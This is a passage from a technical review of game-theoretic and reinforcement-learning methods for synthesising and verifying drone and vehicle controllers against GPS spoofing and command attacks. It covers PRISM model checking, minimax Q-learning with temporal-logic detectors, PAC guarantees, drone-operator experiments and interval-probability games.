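Larger cells would reduce both numbers. With cells one kilometre wide, the map would again be 10 by 10, but the model would treat each square kilometre as a single place. A small hazard would block a whole cell, and an error of several hundred metres could be missing from the model. Elfar and colleagues suggest approximate model checking for longer horizons and finer maps, though the results would be less accurate.

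### An operator in place of the attacker

In a forerunner of the drone studies, the uncertainty comes from the operator. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, modelled a drone that watches a road network with six waypoints. The drone mostly flies itself, but the operator steers the camera, decides whether a picture is good enough and chooses the next road at three of the waypoints. After a bad picture, the drone flies another loop, which takes 10 time units. Each stretch of road takes 60.

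In the first version of the model, all of the operator's behavior is probabilistic. The operator is less likely to take a good picture under a high workload, and even less likely after a certain number of tasks. Feng and colleagues describe their parameters as fictional but consistent with trends in research on human performance. The combined model has around 60,000 states.

PRISM computed a trade-off between speed and risk for a mission to three waypoints. On average, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times. A plan that never enters them needs at least 1,040 time units. The operator's habits in choosing roads affected this trade-off more than image quality did, and fatigue seemed to matter least. Because the parameters were invented, this ranking describes only how the model behaves.

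The second version is a stochastic game in which the operator, though not hostile, can choose any road, including the worst. An operator with complete control could send the drone round the same three waypoints forever, and no strategy could guarantee that the mission ends. Feng and colleagues therefore add a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. The protected first move in the spoofing studies has the same purpose. A designer can estimate a delegation probability from training flights, but cannot use past flights to determine how long a future attacker will wait.

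PRISM's web page on this case study, *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, contains the code for both versions. They differ in one line that looks like a mistake. In the first version, a tired operator with a high workload sometimes takes a bad picture. In the game version, both outcomes of the same step lead to a good picture, so this operator never fails. The error affects only missions long enough for the operator to tire, and it makes them look faster than they should. A model checker cannot detect this kind of mistake because the faulty line is a valid description of a different operator.

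### Road vehicles

There is little evidence for road vehicles. *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2013) used PRISM-games to compute strategies for a car driving through English villages, with road maps from OpenStreetMap. The game's opponent chooses traffic hazards and does not attack the car's sensors or commands.

Each stretch of road has up to two possible hazards, drawn at random, and hazards are more likely on longer roads. The opponent picks one of them, and the car then chooses a reaction. The table shows the probability that each reaction ends in an accident.

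| Hazard | Reactions and probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | brake 0.01, change lane 0.03, honk 0.04 |
| Traffic jam | honk 0.01, make a U-turn 0.02 |
| Obstacle | change lane 0.02, make a U-turn 0.02 |

A single strategy has to get the car to its destination with probability at least 0.7, avoid accidents with probability at least 0.7, and collect an expected road-quality score of at least 6. Chen and colleagues computed strategies for Charlton-on-Otmoor, with 43 stretches of road and 501 states, and for Islip, with 125 stretches and 1,527 states.

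These games are much smaller than the drone's, but each state is harder to compute because the car must meet several requirements at once. With one requirement, value iteration stores a single number per state. With three, it stores the set of all combinations of values the car can achieve from that state, which forms a three-dimensional shape. The number of corners of this shape can grow exponentially over the iterations, so the program rounds their coordinates down to a coarser scale. The result may therefore understate what the car can achieve, but never overstates it.

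The requirements are undemanding. A car that braked for every pedestrian would get through 35 such encounters without an accident with probability 0.70, which is too dangerous to be allowed on the road. The strategies also produce some odd routes. In Islip, the car sometimes takes roads that lead away from its destination, because the strategy is designed to meet all three targets and is not strictly required to reach the destination.

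Banik and Bopardikar (2020), in *Secure Route Planning Using Dynamic Games with Stopping States*, do include an attacker. A drone or connected car chooses a route through a road network, and the attacker chooses one road to attack it on. At every step on that road, the vehicle decides whether to scan for attacks and the attacker simultaneously decides whether to strike. If both act in the same step, the vehicle permanently disables the attack.

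In their example, a scan costs 30 units, an undetected attack costs 70 and a quiet step without a scan costs 10. The best plan, worked out here from their formula, is to scan at random:

| Steps left on the road | Probability of scanning now | Expected cost of the remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 73.9 |

A vehicle that scanned at all three steps would incur a cost of 90 if the attacker never struck, and one that never scanned could incur 210. Random scanning has a lower worst-case expected cost than either, because the attacker cannot tell which steps are safe to attack. The formula leaves out travel costs after the vehicle catches the attacker, so the expected costs are somewhat too low.

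Banik and Bopardikar then treat the choice of route as a second game and compare it with a simpler method that finds the shortest path, using each road's cost under attack as its length. In networks of 14 junctions where every junction connects to every other, the full game lowers the cost by 16 per cent but takes nearly 700 times as long to compute. In sparse networks, where a junction has two or three roads, it lowers the cost by only 4 per cent and takes about 100 times as long. Real road networks are closer to the sparse case, so the simpler method's routes are only slightly worse on them.

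The study uses formulas and linear programming rather than a model checker, and it calculates an expected cost rather than the probability of arriving safely. In its model, a scan always catches an attack in progress, so the results don't cover stealthy attacks. Neither study covers platoons, which are lines of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio.

### Controllers from logic without probabilities

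Controllers can also be designed without probabilities. *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System Based on Reactive Synthesis* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) computes drone controllers from temporal logic in a game between the drone and its surroundings. It uses GR(1), a restricted form of the logic, to require that the drone reach its goals again and again if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Synthesis for unrestricted temporal logic can take double-exponential time, whereas GR(1) synthesis takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states.

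Such a controller meets its requirement on every run that the assumptions allow. If no controller can do this, the program reports failure, even if some controller would succeed 99 times out of 100. A geolocation task that might fail every time would therefore make a mission impossible to guarantee, unless the designer assumed that the task succeeds again and again. With that assumption, the program could guarantee that the drone eventually arrives, but could not give a time limit or a probability.

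Yang and colleagues list 13 threats, from replaced components to false video, and give each a formula, an alarm and a countermeasure. They tested one, a command attack, in a simulation with the autopilot software ArduPilot. A drone patrolled five zones until the attacker deleted its waypoints and sent new ones leading into a no-fly zone. The controller detected the attack and returned the drone to its launch site.

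The rule for this attack is, in simplified notation:

G ( waypoints cleared ∧ motors armed ∧ automatic mode ∧ new waypoints ∧ in no-fly zone → X alarm )

X means "at the next step". Since "in no-fly zone" is one of the alarm's conditions, the alarm can sound only after the drone has entered the zone, so the rule guarantees a prompt return but does not prevent entry.

Their general pattern for command attacks is described as forbidding risky behaviour for five time steps after a risky command, but the formula uses F ("eventually") where this meaning needs G ("always"). It therefore requires only that the drone behave safely at some moment during those steps. A synthesis program would accept as correct a controller that let the drone behave dangerously at all the other moments.

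For GPS spoofing, the pattern checks the satellite signal against its expected direction of arrival and against the drone's inertial sensors, which measure its motion independently. If they disagree, the drone hovers. A stealthy attack would not trigger this response. Even when the check detects an attack, hovering helps only if the drone can hold its place without satellite signals, because a drone that uses the false position to hover will drift as the attacker changes that position.

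## Strategies learned in simulation against command attacks

A model checker can compute a defence only after the designer has supplied every transition probability. *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) relies on these probabilities. It models a controller and an attacker as a stochastic game and uses value iteration to maximise the worst-case probability of completing a task in temporal logic. Bozkurt and colleagues' program learns a defence against command attacks by trial and error in simulation, without being given the probabilities or the cells each move can reach.

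In each round of the game, the controller chooses a compass direction. The attacker sees this command and either lets it through or replaces it, and the cell the robot then reaches depends on chance. Both players always know the robot's true cell. The learned strategy relies on this knowledge because it is a table with entries for each cell, so a drone under GPS spoofing would look up the wrong entry.

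### Writing the detector into the objective

The controller wins if the robot completes its task or the detector catches the attacker:

win = task ∨ caught

Bozkurt and colleagues define "caught" using two labels for the robot's moves. *Anomaly* marks a move that ends in a cell where the command should not have taken the robot. *Attack* marks a move whose command the attacker replaced. The detector always picks up anomalies but can identify attacks only during a close inspection.

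A simple detector raises an alarm after two anomalies close together:

alarm = F ( anomaly ∧ X F≤m anomaly )

Here F≤m means "now or within the next m steps", so the second anomaly must come within m + 1 steps of the first. Adding more nested terms makes the detector require three or more anomalies.

An alarm alone cannot count as "caught", because the controller could then win by waiting for a false one, or bring it on sooner by driving over slippery ground. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore let an alarm start a high-alert period, during which the system inspects itself closely and detects any attack:

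caught = F ( anomaly ∧ X F≤m ( anomaly ∧ X F≤n attack ) )

A false alarm alone no longer wins the game. The attacker also has to strike during the n + 1 steps of high alert.

This formula still gives the controller too much credit, because an attacker may accept being caught if the last attack ruins the mission. If a robot on high alert is next to a pit and the attacker pushes it in, the formula counts that as a win for the controller. The final version replaces *attack* with a longer condition:

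caught = F ( anomaly ∧ X F≤m ( anomaly ∧ X F≤n ( attack ∧ X F attack ) ) )

In the model, the controller wins through the detector only if another attack follows a detected one. Bozkurt and colleagues assume that the operator removes the attacker after the first detection, so in reality no other attack would follow. In the model, the attacker stops after a detection because another attack would make it lose at once, and the controller still has to complete its task. The guarantee depends on the operator removing the attacker and on an inspection that never misses an attack.

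The controller can still gain from a false alarm. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to pause during high alert, so each alarm gives the robot n + 1 steps without an attack, and the formula does not penalize the inspection. Bozkurt and colleagues reduce this incentive by discounting later success more heavily, which discourages waiting. This conflicts with the convergence theorem, which requires almost no discounting.

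### Turning the formula into rewards

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the formula must be converted into a reward rule. The first step is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the labels at each step and stores what matters for the formula. For the detector, it has to record whether the last move was an anomaly, how much of the high-alert period is left, and whether the system has already detected an attack.

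The program then combines the automaton with the game to form a product game, in which each state pairs a state of the original game with a state of the automaton. Because the automaton's state records the relevant history, each player needs only one fixed action per product state. The automaton for a complicated task can be very large, since its size may grow double-exponentially with the length of the formula. Adding the detector to the task enlarges the game much less, because the product game grows only in proportion to the size of the detector's automaton.

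In the simplest case, the automaton has one accepting pair: a set B of good states and a set C of bad states. A run satisfies the formula if it visits B infinitely often and C only finitely often. For a patrol robot, B could contain the states where it completes a round, and C the states where it is outside the safe region.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the reward rule. The learner receives a small reward of 1 − γ_B at each visit to B and nothing elsewhere. At every step it multiplies all later rewards by a discount factor, which is γ_B in B, γ_C in C and γ in all other states, with γ_C < γ_B < γ < 1. The paper's experiments used γ_C = 0.99, γ_B = 0.9999 and γ = 0.999999. The table, calculated for this report from the rule, shows the total value of three patrols that start in B, first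 with these factors and then with factors closer to 1.

| Patrol | γ_C = 0.99, γ_B = 0.9999, γ = 0.999999 | γ_C = 0.999, γ_B = 1 − 10⁻⁶, γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to B every 10 steps, never enters C | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Returns to B every 100 steps, never enters C | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Returns to B every 10 steps, enters C once a round | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |

As the factors approach 1 in the right proportions, the value of any pair of strategies approaches the probability that the run satisfies the formula. When the factors are below 1, the value also depends on speed. Suppose a risky patrol fails at the start with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns every 10 steps, while a slow patrol never fails. With the experimental factors, the risky patrol's value is 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.64, which is higher than the slow patrol's. With factors closer to 1, the risky patrol's value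 is 0.69, and the slow patrol has the higher value.

### Learning by playing both sides

Minimax Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. The program plays both the controller and the attacker, and after every step it corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( reward + discount · V(s′) )

V(s′) is the largest entry for the next state if the controller chooses the action there, and the smallest if the attacker does. The learning rate α determines how far one observation shifts an entry. Suppose an entry is 0.40, α is 0.5, there is no reward and the discount is 0.999. If the attacker chooses in the next state, between two actions with entries of 0.70 and 0.20, then V(s′) is 0.20 and the new entry is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.999 × 0.20 ≈ 0.30.

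Both players usually choose the action with the best estimate but sometimes choose at random, so the program also tries actions with worse estimates. Researchers call the method model-free because the program stores no transition probabilities.

### The convergence theorem and its conditions

For a formula with one accepting pair, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a controller strategy with the highest possible worst-case probability of winning. They assume that the discount factors are close enough to 1, that the program keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

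How close to 1 the discount factors must be depends on the game. Finitely many strategies choose one fixed action per product state, so there is a smallest nonzero gap between their success probabilities. The discount factors must be close enough to 1 that a strategy's speed cannot make up for a gap of this size. Calculating the gap requires a model of the game, which the designers this method is meant for don't have. Bozkurt and colleagues instead start with a smaller γ and raise it slowly until the program settles on a satisfactory strategy.

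If the automaton has several accepting pairs, the procedure still runs, but the theorem gives only a lower bound on the learned strategy's probability of success, and that bound can be very weak. Suppose a robot must either visit depot 1 infinitely often, or visit depot 2 infinitely often and depot 1 only finitely often. The opponent chooses the depot on every trip. One of the two conditions always holds, so the robot succeeds with probability 1. But the method makes the controller commit to one condition after finitely many switches, and the opponent can defeat either commitment, so the lower bound is 0.

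*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) removes the restriction by using a different type of automaton that gives each state a number called a colour. This method needs discount factors even closer to 1. With seven colours and a base parameter of 0.01, the largest factor is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, and learning would be extremely slow. An improved version introduces colours only when the program needs them. On one grid task, the unimproved version needed 100 million steps to converge, and an earlier method by other researchers had not converged after a billion.

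### Two missions on a grid

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the defence on two grids of 7 by 9 cells. A command moves the robot in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Their detector raises an alarm after two anomalies in a row, and the high alert lasts two steps. Without an attacker, an alarm occurs about once every 30 steps. Training took 512,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.999.

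An attacker on such a grid cannot hide a single attack very well. Away from the edges, an unaltered command produces an anomaly with probability 0.2, a sideways replacement with probability 0.9, and a reversed command with probability 1. But one anomaly has no consequences, and after a second one the attacker can pause until the high alert is over.

In the surveillance mission, the robot must keep visiting two places, b and c, and eventually stay inside a safe region for good. Only one cell separates b from c, and all the cells around it are safe. The learned strategy nevertheless takes a long detour, because on the short route the attacker can replace two commands in a row with "east" and push the robot out of the safe region with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

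A designer might accept that risk on a single trip, or add a third safe cell as a margin. On an endless patrol, however, the attacker can repeat the attack every round. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.36¹⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, so the robot would leave the safe region repeatedly. The worst-case probability of completing the mission by the short route is therefore 0.

The learned attacker does nothing in three of the first four cells on the robot's most likely path. Bozkurt and colleagues explain that attacking early would waste its opportunity to cause two anomalies in a row, which is more valuable where the robot is close to the edge of the safe region. Testing a defence only against random disturbances would not expose it to this behaviour.

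In the other mission, the robot must visit four places in order and never enter a danger zone. Its estimated chance of success is lowest on the right-hand side of the grid, where its path to the left passes within two cells of the danger zone. From there, the attacker can replace three commands in a row and move the robot into the zone with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The first two successful attacks set off the alarm, so the third is certain to be detected. The attacker still makes the third attack because it has a 0.8 probability of moving the robot into the zone, which makes the mission fail.

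During high alert, the attacker acts in only five cells. Four are next to the danger zone, and in the fifth it makes a last attempt to keep the robot from its final destination. The longer formula for "caught" accounts for attacks like this last one. With the shorter formula, the attacker would lose by making such an attempt, so training would prepare the robot for a more cautious opponent than it might face.

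### What the trained strategy lacks

The convergence theorem holds only in the limit of endless training, so it gives no error bound for a program that stops after 512,000 episodes. The success probabilities shown for the second mission are the program's own estimates, and the study doesn't compute the worst-case success probability of the strategies it obtained.

The experiment differs from the theorem in its learning rate. The rate fell from 0.5 to 0.05, so the last observation of an action still moved its estimate 5 per cent of the way towards the new value. If an action leads to certain success with probability 0.8 and to certain failure otherwise, its estimate at a constant rate of 0.05 would keep fluctuating around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. When the values of two actions differ by less than that, chance can decide which one ends up in the strategy.

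Stopping training early can have worse effects in larger games. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025) show in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* that when a game has too many states to explore them all, the learned strategy can do much worse than its table of estimates implies, because the opponent may have replies that the program never tried. They suggest choosing training moves that cover a given set of opponent strategies. The estimates then hold at least against that set, but an attacker can choose a strategy outside it.

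### Checking the result with a model checker

If a model exists, a model checker can supply the missing certificate by computing the lowest probability of success that any attacker can cause against the learned strategy, regardless of how the strategy was produced or whether training had converged. In their later study, Bozkurt and colleagues use PRISM this way to score learned robot strategies during training, which was possible because they had built the grids themselves and knew every probability.

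Once the controller's strategy is fixed, only one player is left, so ordinary PRISM is sufficient. This matters for endless missions because, according to *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, PRISM-games supports safety and reachability requirements but not general long-run ones, and the learning tool Mungojerrie handles long-run requirements but guarantees the best strategy only in the limit.

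The same check works for strategies stored in a neural network. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the tool COOL-MC, which queries the network for an action in each state the strategy can reach and adds only the outcomes of that action to the model. The model checker Storm computes the probability over the whole model instead of estimating it from sample runs. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) applies model checking to several trained agents that take turns. For a security guarantee, the analyst must leave the attacker's choices open, because fixing a trained attacker as well would give the exact probability of success against only that attacker.

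Without a model, the usual substitute for a formal guarantee is a test. Bozkurt and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to touch two targets repeatedly while an opponent placed an obstacle, and estimated its success rate from 100 test episodes at a time. In training, the opponent chose from five random positions the one that was worst for the arm by the learner's own estimates. If those estimates wrongly rated a position as harmless, the opponent would tend not to choose it.

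### Guarantees after a finite amount of training

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee would cover a real, finite training run, which the limit theorem does not. Under such a guarantee, the learned strategy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of samples known in advance. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) notes that few researchers have analysed how minimax Q-learning performs after finitely many steps.

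For many temporal-logic tasks, such a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that, even without an attacker, it exists only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle. Suppose a patrol robot has a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ per step of leaving its zone for good. The chance that it leaves during the 512 million steps of the grid training is only about 5 per cent. The program would most likely rate the patrol as safe, but on an endless patrol the robot is certain to leave. A drone mission with a step limit avoids this problem.

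Researchers have therefore looked for assumptions that make learning possible. For models with one player, the algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) needs only one additional parameter to cover all temporal-logic tasks.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) gives a guarantee for two-player games in which the players take turns, as in the command-attack game. The learning algorithm needs a bound on a measure of how long it takes to reach the target when the target is reachable. The number of samples then grows only polynomially with the size of the game, that bound and the required precision. Because the result is about reaching a target, it would cover a delivery but not an endless patrol.

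The opponent has to cooperate during training by trying all its moves. If it always makes a harmless move, the program learns nothing about the others, and the opponent can use them afterwards. A robot therefore cannot learn a reliable defence from encounters with real attackers, who may hold back. It needs a simulated attacker that tries every available move, but that attacker has only the moves the designer thought of.

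He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, treat games in which two players move at the same time. Their algorithm looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the vehicle's half of such a pair is within 2ε of its best guarantee. The algorithm assumes that one program controls both players during training, that it knows which outcomes are possible, and that it can reach every relevant combination of state and actions with at least some probability p. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of sample runs is at most

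R² · H⁴ · S² · A / (p · ε²)

where R is the largest reward, H the horizon, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. For a game with 63 cells, 16 pairs of actions, a horizon of 20 steps, R = 1, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹³ runs. That is some 20 million times the number of episodes in the grid studies. The bound covers the worst game of that size, so most games should need far fewer runs, but it shows how much a general guarantee can cost even for a tiny map.

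Certifying a strategy that is already trained is easier, because statistical model checking can estimate the worst case against it from samples. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the general procedure, which uses observed frequencies to bound each transition probability and then computes bounds on the result that hold with a chosen level of confidence. The procedure requires a list of the possible outcomes, or at least a lower bound on the probability of any outcome that can occur.

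The training runs on the two grids would have provided more than enough data. There are only 63 × 4 = 252 combinations of a cell and an executed command. Spread evenly, 512 million steps would give each combination about two million observations, enough to measure a probability of 0.8 to within about 0.001. The model-free method discards these data to save memory, which is worthwhile in games with very many states but unnecessary on a map this small. A certificate computed from such data would cover the simulated robot, but a real robot that slips more often would need new measurements.

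## Experiments with drone operators, and guarantees that allow for error in the probabilities

A robot's slip rate is easy to measure because the robot can repeat the same move thousands of times. The drone games require the probability that a human operator answers a geolocation task correctly, which is harder to measure. The model checker treats this probability as exact for every pair of true and believed cells. To estimate it for their larger map, Elfar and colleagues observed operators in a simulator, then trained a predictor on a survey about pictures.

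### Operators in a simulator

In the RESCHU-SA simulator, one operator supervises several drones on a map. According to Duke University, some regions of the map have many recognisable features and others have few, and researchers can add noise or delays to the simulated video.

Thirty-six people each flew two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. They had to send the drones to targets, keep them out of hazard zones and count road intersections in the camera picture. Over the two missions, each operator received 15 warnings that a drone might be under GPS spoofing, and seven of these were false alarms. After a warning, the operator could do a geolocation task and then either send the drone home or let it fly on.

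The experiment produced 641 geolocation attempts, in which operators compared three kinds of feature:

| What the operator compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Together, these figures give an error rate of about 17 per cent. Comparing roads looks like the most reliable method, but a gap as large as the one between roads and terrain would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time if all three methods were equally good. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) analysed operators' behaviour with a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen stages of a task from visible actions. They identified two dominant strategies and found no significant difference in how often each led to the right answer.

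Operators recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 84 per cent of the false alarms. Missing an attack is the more dangerous mistake, because the operator then confirms a false position. But on a flight with three checks and no attack, the chance that the operator wrongly reports at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.84³, or 41 per cent.

The attacks in the experiment were easier to notice than some that the game allows. They turned the drone by 30 to 60 degrees, roughly one compass step, so an operator could see the ground moving in the wrong direction. In the game, the attacker can divert a single move, after which the drone flies parallel to its planned track, one cell to the side. The picture then moves in the expected direction, although it shows the wrong ground. The 78 per cent figure does not cover attacks of this kind.

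Operators also had good reason to look closely, since about half of the warnings were real. In routine use, an advisory program would request checks on flights that are almost never under attack. People tend to become less attentive when nothing happens, and the experiment did not examine this effect.

### From picture ratings to probabilities

A 10 by 10 map has 10,000 pairs of true and believed cells. Estimating a probability of about 0.8 to within 0.05 takes roughly 250 attempts for each pair, so 641 attempts would be enough for only two or three pairs. Elfar and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict the probability from features of the true and believed cells.

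They labelled each place by hand with its terrain, its road layout and its landmarks, and computed how closely the road patterns of two places match. In a survey, each participant rated 100 pairs of places on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar). The predictor consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and averages their outputs. Its result, f̂, is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how similar people would find the two places. The game then uses

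probability of a correct check = f̂ if the two places are the same, and 1 − f̂ if they are different

This measures how similar two places look, which is not the same as how often an operator answers correctly. Suppose every participant gives two different places a rating of 4. With the simplest conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, f̂ is 0.25 and the game uses a probability of 0.75. But every operator might report a mismatch, because they all find the places fairly dissimilar, and the true probability would then be close to 1. The prediction can also be too high, because the survey showed pictures side by side, while an operator must compare moving video with a map and supervise other drones at the same time. The paper does not compare the predictor's output with operators' answers in the simulator.

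The predictor's root-mean-square error, roughly the size of a typical error, is 0.635. This must be in rating points, because always predicting 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would give an error of at most 0.5. The ratings span four points, so the error corresponds to about 0.16 on the probability scale. Some of it may come from disagreement between participants rather than the predictor. Still, if three checks each have a predicted probability of success of 0.80, the predicted chance that all three succeed is 0.51. That chance would be 0.26 if the true probability for each check were 0.64, and 0.88 if it were 0.96.

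Searching for the best plan can make such errors worse. Suppose ten possible checkpoints all have a true probability of 0.80, and the estimates are typically off by 0.05 in either direction. The program picks the checkpoint with the highest estimate, which will be about 0.88 on average. The model's attacker has the opposite effect, because it steers the drone towards the cells with the lowest estimates. Whether the final guarantee is too high or too low depends on which effect is stronger on the map.

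### A test of the synthesised routes

Elfar and colleagues also asked people to judge the routes indirectly. For a given target, they computed the shortest route and the safest route, and listed the places an attacker could divert a drone to from each. Participants saw a picture of the target and pictures of two other places, one that the drone could reach only from the shortest route and one that it could reach only from the safest. They chose the picture that was less likely to be confused with the target.

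One group of participants chose both kinds of picture about equally often. In interviews, they said they had too little time to look at both pictures and had mostly picked the upper one. The order of the pictures was random, so their answers are no evidence about the routes. The other group felt they had enough time, and judged the places on the safest route easier to tell apart from the target.

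The second group's answers support the predictor, but only on the kind of question it was trained to answer. The participants compared pictures and did not fly the routes, so the test does not show that operators would detect more attacks on those routes. The paper does not say how many people took part. The first group's difficulty is relevant to real missions, because an operator with many checks to complete on a short flight would also be in a hurry.

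### Skill, workload and repeated checks

In the game, the chance of a successful check depends only on the two places. Elfar and colleagues say they leave out the operator's skill and workload, and assume that repeating a task does not change its chance of success.

The experiment gives some support for leaving out workload. The number of drones had no significant effect on how well operators identified attacks, although drones suffered far more damage from hazard zones when operators supervised six instead of three (an average score of 31.4 compared with 9.6). But each mission lasted only 18 minutes, so the data are weak evidence about a full working day. Participants who spent more time counting intersections were also right about attacks less often.

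Participants with more video game experience identified attacks more reliably, and the two who played every day made no mistakes. An average can hide such differences. Suppose half of all operators are right with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65. Using the average of 0.80, the game gives a 0.51 chance that three checks all succeed, but the true chance is 0.86 for a strong operator and 0.27 for a weak one.

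Professional experience may help less than one would expect. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna. In one scenario, false readings led the pilot towards the wrong airport while a map on a second screen still showed the true position. Pilots could detect the attack by comparing the screens, much as in a geolocation task, but no warning prompted them to do so. In a questionnaire before the flights, the most advanced pilots expressed more confidence in GPS than the others, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). Pilots with more confidence in GPS may be slower to doubt it.

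The assumption that a repeated check is as likely to succeed as the first can have an even larger effect. If a check succeeds with probability 0.8 and the drone can try twice, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (0.04 + 0.16ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. This gives the model's 0.96 for independent attempts (ρ = 0), 0.88 for ρ = 0.5, and 0.8 for attempts that always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1).

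Some correlation is likely, because whatever caused the first mistake is probably still present at the second attempt. In the experiment, participants who took longer to judge the warnings were right less often, which suggests that a hard case may stay hard however long the operator looks. Differences in skill also create correlation, even if each operator's attempts are independent. In that case, with the strong and weak operators above, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 0.94.

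On a mission with three checkpoints and two attempts at each, the probability computed from the game would be 0.96³ = 0.88. If the second attempt always repeats the result of the first, the true probability is 0.51.

Correlation between checkpoints can raise the drone's chance of passing them all. If an operator is either right at all three checkpoints or wrong at all three, that chance is 0.80, compared with 0.51 for independent checks. But if nothing is known about how the results are related, the highest probability that can be guaranteed is 0.40, because in the worst case no two of the three failures, each with probability 0.2, happen on the same flight.

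A cautious designer could count only the first attempt at each place, or allow a second one only after the drone has moved to a different area. Asking a different operator would also help, though the same resemblance can mislead both operators.

The game also assumes that operators carry out every check the advisory program requests. Elfar and colleagues warn that the protocols may be ineffective if operators do not trust the automation. If an operator ignored one request in ten, a success probability of 0.80 would fall to 0.72, and the chance of passing three checks would fall from 0.51 to 0.37.

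### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

A designer who is unsure of a probability can give the model checker a range. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extend PRISM-games to interval games, in which every uncertain transition has a lower and an upper bound. The true probabilities can be any numbers within these bounds that add up to 1. As in the models of Latha and colleagues, an imaginary opponent, here called nature, picks the values that are worst for the vehicle:

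V(s) = max over vehicle strategies of ( min over attacker strategies and over probabilities within the bounds of Pr(requirement met from s) )

The attacker and nature have the same aim, so the program can treat them as a single player. This turns the interval game into an ordinary game against a stronger opponent, and He and Parker prove that both games have the same value. They also prove that it makes no difference whether nature chooses the probabilities before or after the players move. Their method covers games where both players move at the same time, and turn-based games like the drone's are a special case.

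Value iteration needs one extra step to find the worst probabilities the bounds allow for each action. The program first assigns each outcome its lower-bound probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome and moving to the next worst whenever an outcome reaches its upper bound. The table shows this for a drone that flies to a checkpoint and asks for a check (all figures are invented).

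| Outcome | Value of the next state | Bounds | Point estimate | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone is lost on the way | 0 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Check fails | 0.4 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Check succeeds | 0.9 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.87, which leaves 0.13 to distribute. Of this, 0.06 goes to the loss of the drone, which brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.07 goes to the failed check. The value of the action is then 0.17 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.743, compared with 0.78 for the point estimates.

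Small uncertainties in the probabilities grow over a mission. Suppose a drone must pass three checks in a row. If the designer estimates the probability of passing each check at 0.8, the estimated probability of success is 0.51. If the designer knows only that each probability is between 0.75 and 0.85, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.42 and the highest possible is 0.61. With eight checks, the range is 0.10 to 0.27, so the best case is almost three times the worst.

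In this example, the designer could get the guaranteed figure from an ordinary game by entering 0.75, because a successful check always leaves the drone better off than a failed one. The interval method is more useful when an action has several uncertain outcomes, or when the worse outcome is not clear in advance.

Ranges can also change the strategy. Suppose one checkpoint has an estimated probability of 0.85 but a range of 0.60 to 0.95, because few operators have tried it. Another has an estimate of 0.80 and a range of 0.75 to 0.85. A program that uses the estimates sends the drone to the first checkpoint, and one that uses the ranges sends it to the second.

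The number of ranges the guarantee depends on also matters. If a mission uses 50, each with 95 per cent confidence, two or three can be expected to miss the true value. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 50 at once, the designer needs 99.9 per cent confidence in each, which takes about 2.8 times as many attempts for the same width.

### Results with intervals

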